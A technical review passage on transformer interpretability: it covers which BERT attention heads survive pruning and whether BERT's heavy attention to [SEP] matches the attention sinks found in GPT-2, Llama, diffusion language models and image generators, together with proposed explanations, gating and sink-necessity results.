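The right-hand side follows from the chain rule, where $g_i$ is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token $i$. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, along with feed-forward networks, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

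Many heads are dispensable. About 22% of heads were enough when Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads alone, and 49% when they pruned feed-forward networks as well. Which heads survived depended heavily on the random starting values of the output layer. Across five starts, agreement on the surviving heads was 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, and random selections of the same size usually did almost as well after retraining.

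Prasanna and colleagues sorted the maps with an image classifier and looked at the heads that survived pruning in all five runs. Compared with all 144 heads, the survivors had considerably more block and vertical maps. If vertical heads were idle, pruning should have removed them first, since a head whose output is always near zero has a score near zero. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article about the same study, instead lists block and vertical+diagonal maps as more common among the survivors, but it reports a notable increase in vertical maps on MRPC and QQP.

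Heads with heterogeneous attention maps, the kind most likely to reflect grammar, were no more likely than others to survive pruning (correlation 0.015). The correlation was only 0.025 when Prasanna and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the vectors that the tokens supply, which reduces the influence of delimiters. On three tasks, the surviving heads still had many vertical maps after this correction.

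One explanation is that a head can be idle for most tokens and still matter for a few, which may be true of the direct-object head. The scoring method could also contribute, because Prasanna and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer, so some heads look important even in a layer where every head adds little. The classifier also makes errors, with an F1 of 0.81 on ordinary maps and 0.74 on corrected ones.

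Guan and colleagues found that their question-answering model lost only 1.4 points when they removed all its vertical heads, which appears to conflict with Prasanna and colleagues' result. However, Guan and colleagues used BERT-large and classified each head by its average over many inputs, whereas Prasanna and colleagues classified individual attention maps in BERT-base. One could find out whether the disagreement is real by removing all of BERT-base's vertical heads together on the GLUE tasks and comparing the drop in score with that from removing random groups of heads of the same size.

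## Is this the same thing as an attention sink in later language models?

BERT's heavy attention to [SEP] fits the usual definition of an attention sink and probably has the same basic cause, which is that attention weights must sum to 1. In models that read from left to right, however, the sink is usually the first token, which can't hold any information about the text after it. The position of BERT's main sink, [SEP], varies between inputs, and it could hold information about the whole text.

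### The first token in GPT-2 and Llama

In April 2019, Vig noticed that many heads in GPT-2 put all their attention on the first token. Vig guessed that this "null pattern" appears when the input lacks whatever the head responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the effect in GPT-2 small on Wikipedia sentences. The first token received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 14% in a sentence of average length (28 tokens), because early tokens have few others to attend to. Vig and Belinkov left this "null attention" out of their analysis because attention seemed to go to the first token by default. This explanation is almost the same as the no-op idea Clark and colleagues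 proposed the same month, and neither group tested it. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024).

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text while storing the keys and values of only a limited number of tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept just the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the original tokens' meaning hardly mattered.

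In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives the first token more than half its attention, in every layer except the lowest two. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that each token's attention weights must sum to one, so attention it doesn't need still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later token.

### Does [SEP] meet the definition?

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues show BERT-base's attention maps for one sentence, and [SEP] gets disproportionate attention in most layers. They conclude that attention sinks are universal in Transformers, which is a lot to infer from one sentence. But the BERT result itself is reliable, since it agrees with Clark and colleagues' measurements on 1,000 passages.

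*Attention Sink in Transformers* adds a second condition, that a sink must carry little information as well as receive a very large share of attention. The survey counts both [SEP] and [CLS] as sinks. The short vectors of [SEP] support counting it as one, but the evidence for [CLS] is mixed.

The survey also defines a sink numerically, as a token whose column total in the attention map exceeds the average by some factor, such as 1,000. No token in BERT could meet that threshold, because column totals average 1 and can't exceed the number of tokens, which is at most 512. A rule based on the share of attention a token receives would allow a fairer comparison.

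### BERT and left-to-right models compared

| | BERT | GPT-2 and Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sink | [CLS], then [SEP], then periods and commas | the first token, sometimes others |
| Why it is available | [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and never masked | every later token can attend to it |
| Value vector | short, especially for [SEP] | short |
| Extreme values | in a few coordinates, mostly at delimiters | in a few coordinates, at the sink |
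| Layers | the sink changes with depth | weak or absent in the lowest layers, then mostly stable |
| Can it hold information about the rest of the text? | yes | no, if it is the first token |

BERT's delimiter tokens most closely match later attention sinks in their value vectors and extreme values. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the sinks in a chat version of Llama-2-7B have far longer internal vectors than other tokens, but much shorter keys and values.

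Sinks in left-to-right models can also fall on punctuation and special tokens, so they differ less from BERT's than they first appear to. One of the two sinks that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B was a period. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) report that the sinks of Transformer-XL, an older left-to-right model, fall on punctuation and special tokens instead of the first token. They attribute this to its training on successive blocks of text, in which tokens can also attend to the previous block, so the first token of a block is not the first one available.

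### How GPT-2 finds its first token

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to specific parameters. Like BERT, GPT-2 adds a learned offset $b_Q$ to its queries, which splits each dot product into two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q)\cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on the attending token $i$. If this part is large for some token $j$, every token gets a high score with $j$, and the attention map has a vertical stripe. In GPT-2, this part is unusually large for the first token. The first feed-forward network turns the position vector of position 1 into a vector with extreme values at three coordinates, and the key matrices link those coordinates to the query offset.

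To test this, they changed one component at a time and measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of a 40-token input gave the first token. If those tokens spread their attention evenly, the first token would get 3.4%.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3% |
| remove the first token's word vector | 56.1% |
| give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
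| set all query offsets to zero | 25.1% |
| remove the three extreme coordinates from the keys | 36.7% |
| remove three random coordinates from the keys | 56.3% |

GPT-2's sink therefore depends on position, not on the word there. BERT's attention to [SEP] can't depend on position in this way, because the position of [SEP] varies with the length of the input. It must depend on the token's identity or segment. [CLS] is always first, so attention to it could depend on its position or on these other features.

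Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't test BERT, but BERT also has query offsets, so the second part of the formula could produce stripes such as those of head 8-4. Setting BERT's query offsets to zero would show how much of the attention to [SEP] depends on them.

These could be the same phenomenon even if their mechanisms differ. Other models have sinks without query offsets, position vectors or even feed-forward networks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can produce a sink from whatever components are available. Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, must distinguish its first token differently from GPT-2. When Fu and colleagues gave both models a single repeated word, GPT-2 kept its sink but Llama 2 lost it. This is probably because the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector usually differs from those at later positions, which mix information from several tokens.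 If all the tokens are identical, those mixtures match the first token's vector.

### Position bias and models that read in both directions

Left-to-right reading favours early tokens because more tokens can attend to them. Fu and colleagues tested this by inserting the same fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. At position 2, it drew attention away from the first token. When it was inserted at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again. In a left-to-right model, a sink token therefore has to come early as well as be present in every input.

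This bias can't explain BERT, which reads in both directions. Diffusion language models do too, which makes them a useful comparison. They start from a row of [MASK] tokens and fill them in over many steps, using a training task much like BERT's masked language modelling. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied three of them:

- LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch, has sinks on periods, commas, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens.
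- Dream-7B started as a left-to-right model. Its sinks depend mainly on position and often move from right to left as the model fills in the text.
- MMaDA-8B, trained further from LLaDA on images and text, has few sinks, and they mostly stay in place.

LLaDA's training is the closest to BERT's, and its sinks fall on similar tokens. Unlike BERT's sinks, they often move between steps. One likely reason is that BERT always has [CLS] and [SEP] available, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, starts with most of its text masked and its visible tokens keep changing.

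The count of sinks in this study is hard to check because the definition requires a token's average attention to exceed that of the other tokens by 3, and an average attention weight can't be above 1. Rulli and colleagues probably used another scale, such as column totals or percentages.

*One Token Is Enough* adds an experimental test. Its authors gave diffusion models an extra token that attends only to itself, while all other tokens can attend to it. It therefore can't collect any information about the text. These are average scores on five benchmarks for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

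| Extra token | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 38.7 |
| at the start | 46.8 |
| at the end | 46.6 |
| with value vectors fixed at zero | 46.9 |

The token worked equally well at either end of the sequence, so a sink doesn't have to come first in a model that reads in both directions. This removes the main objection to treating [SEP] and GPT-2's first token as the same kind of thing.

As the last row shows, a sink in these diffusion models evidently doesn't have to supply a nonzero constant vector, because one that supplies exactly zero works just as well. But the sinks that LLaDA forms on its own have value vectors of average length 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. If such a sink had 90% of the weight, it could contribute up to 2.12 to the output, and all the other tokens together only 0.76. These natural sinks may therefore do more than act as a no-op, and so may [SEP].

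The two studies disagree on how much sinks matter. Rulli and colleagues found that masking a trained diffusion model's sinks does little harm, whereas left-to-right models are very sensitive to losing theirs. *One Token Is Enough* found that a stable sink improved scores considerably. Both results make sense if other tokens can take over when a diffusion model loses a sink, but training goes better with a reliable one, which BERT has always had.

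Sinks in image generators aren't tied to the first position either. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, the first position is the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time.

### The 2026 proof that some tasks require a sink

The sum-to-one explanation doesn't depend on reading direction. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of it for a simple task. Each input starts with a fixed token that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first.

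Take a model with one attention layer and one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level such that every model whose worst error is below it satisfies

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ other than the trigger}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. In other words, a model that solves the task almost perfectly must put almost all its attention on the first token whenever it has to output zero.

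The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token gave noticeable weight to other ordinary tokens. Its output still has to be zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero. (The proof uses short inputs to rule out larger vectors that cancel out.) But then the trigger token couldn't compute their average, because their content would be gone. Only the first token can have a value vector of zero without losing anything the task needs.

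The sum-to-one rule is essential here. If negative scores become weights of zero and the weights needn't sum to 1, a model can solve the task exactly with no attention on the first token. Small models that Ran-Milo trained on 16-token inputs behaved as predicted under both rules.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only a sink in at least one layer and for at least one token. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head put almost no attention on the first token, while others had clear sinks.

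The task resembles what some real heads do. Ran-Milo cites a case study by Barbero and colleagues (2025) of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. BERT's head 8-10 looks similar, except that direct objects trigger it and it otherwise attends to [SEP].

The proof doesn't cover BERT, however. It assumes left-to-right attention and leaves out the residual connection and layer normalisation. Head 8-10 also retrieves one word, the verb, rather than computing an average. Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to retrieval but hasn't proved it. Even then, the theorem would apply only to models with almost no error, and head 8-10 sometimes picks the wrong verb. The proof still makes the no-op account of BERT more plausible, because it shows that a task can require a sink.

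### Limiting how much tokens mix

Another explanation concerns the whole network more than single heads. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring paints until only one colour is left.

Suppose two tokens have vectors that are single numbers, and each layer replaces each number with 80% of itself plus 20% of the other. The difference between them shrinks to 60% of its size in each layer, so only 0.2% of it is left after 12 layers. If only 2% comes from the other token, 61% is left after 12 layers. A sink with a short value vector could keep the mixing low.

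Barbero and colleagues proposed this role for sinks in left-to-right models, and *One Token Is Enough* adopts it for diffusion models. This proposal is compatible with the no-op account, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens, but it also predicts that sinks should matter more in deeper models.

The explanation could apply to BERT, where each layer mixes tokens only a little. But the residual connection also limits mixing, so the small amount of mixing doesn't show that attention to [SEP] is responsible. One could test whether it is by removing attention to [SEP] and measuring whether the word vectors become more alike from layer to layer.

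### Does gating remove sinks in large models?

Bondarenko and colleagues' work on gated BERT models didn't settle whether attention to [SEP] falls when heads can turn off their output. Results from larger models suggest that it does. Ran-Milo cites Qiu and colleagues (2025) for the finding that sinks don't appear in language models with gated attention, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* also reports that gates reduce sinks and improve performance. These findings fit the sum-to-one explanation well, but they aren't direct evidence about [SEP].

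Gates added late don't always improve a model. *One Token Is Enough* built diffusion models from finished left-to-right models and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks with and without gates. Gates raised the average from 40.6 to 42.9 at 0.5 billion parameters but lowered it from 53.9 to 47.2 at 1.5 billion. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, they raised it from 34.4 to 37.7. A finished model already relies on sinks, so adding gates probably disrupts it.

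Some off switches also work less well than others. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters and added 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

The weights can now sum to less than 1, but the model still relied on its first few tokens. Its perplexity on long text was 19.90 when it kept one of them and 18.01 when it kept four. A likely reason is that turning a head off this way still requires very negative scores, while a gate can do so whatever the scores are. With 1,000 tokens, every score has to be about −9.2 for the weights to sum to 9%.

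Fu and colleagues avoid this problem with a cutoff that adapts to the number of tokens available. They subtract a learned multiple of the even share from each weight and set any negative result to zero. The cutoff starts equal to the even share, so a head that spreads its attention evenly initially outputs exactly zero at any length. This method reduced sinks in their left-to-right models. It would be worth trying in BERT, where the clipped softmax seemed to work poorly when input length changed.

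### Sinks that carry information

The strongest challenge to the no-op account comes from sinks that hold useful information. The design of a left-to-right model makes this nearly impossible for the first token, which can attend only to itself and so has the same vector whatever text follows.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changed this by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, without retraining. Average accuracy in four models that process images and text rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, not much more than the reported standard deviations of around 1 point. The first token also drew less attention afterwards, and the words and images of the prompt drew more.

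This shows that later tokens can use information placed in a sink, but not that sinks normally contain any. The result is still relevant to BERT, because [CLS] and [SEP] can attend to the whole input without such a change. The sink also weakened once it had content, which fits the view that a token works better as a sink when it holds no information.

Vision Transformers are a closer parallel to BERT because they also let every part of the input attend to every other part. According to Xiao and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that some background patches of an image draw heavy attention and store information about the whole image. If BERT's delimiters worked like that, they would hold the kind of summary that Vig suggested. The small gradients for [SEP] are evidence against this, at least for predicting masked words. The evidence makes it more plausible for [CLS].

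Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks that appear in the middle layers, last for 2 to 22 layers and draw less attention than the first token. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens such as the 1,120th behave normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward network then gives them extremely long vectors that point in almost the same direction as the first token's. Attention to the first token is weakest at about this depth, so the secondary sinks may compensate.

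Secondary sinks come late enough in the text to have gathered information from earlier tokens, but it isn't clear how much of it they retain. Wong and colleagues identify sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token, which leaves at most 31% of a vector's length for anything else.

BERT's shift of attention from [CLS] to [SEP] around layer 5 looks like a similar handover, but the 11 model families in the study did not include BERT, and several of them had no secondary sinks. Comparing the vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] layer by layer would show whether the resemblance is more than superficial. If the [SEP] vector turned towards the [CLS] vector as [SEP] took over the attention, the two markers would be acting as one sink at two positions. If the vectors kept different directions, the heavy attention to [CLS] in the early layers might need a separate explanation.
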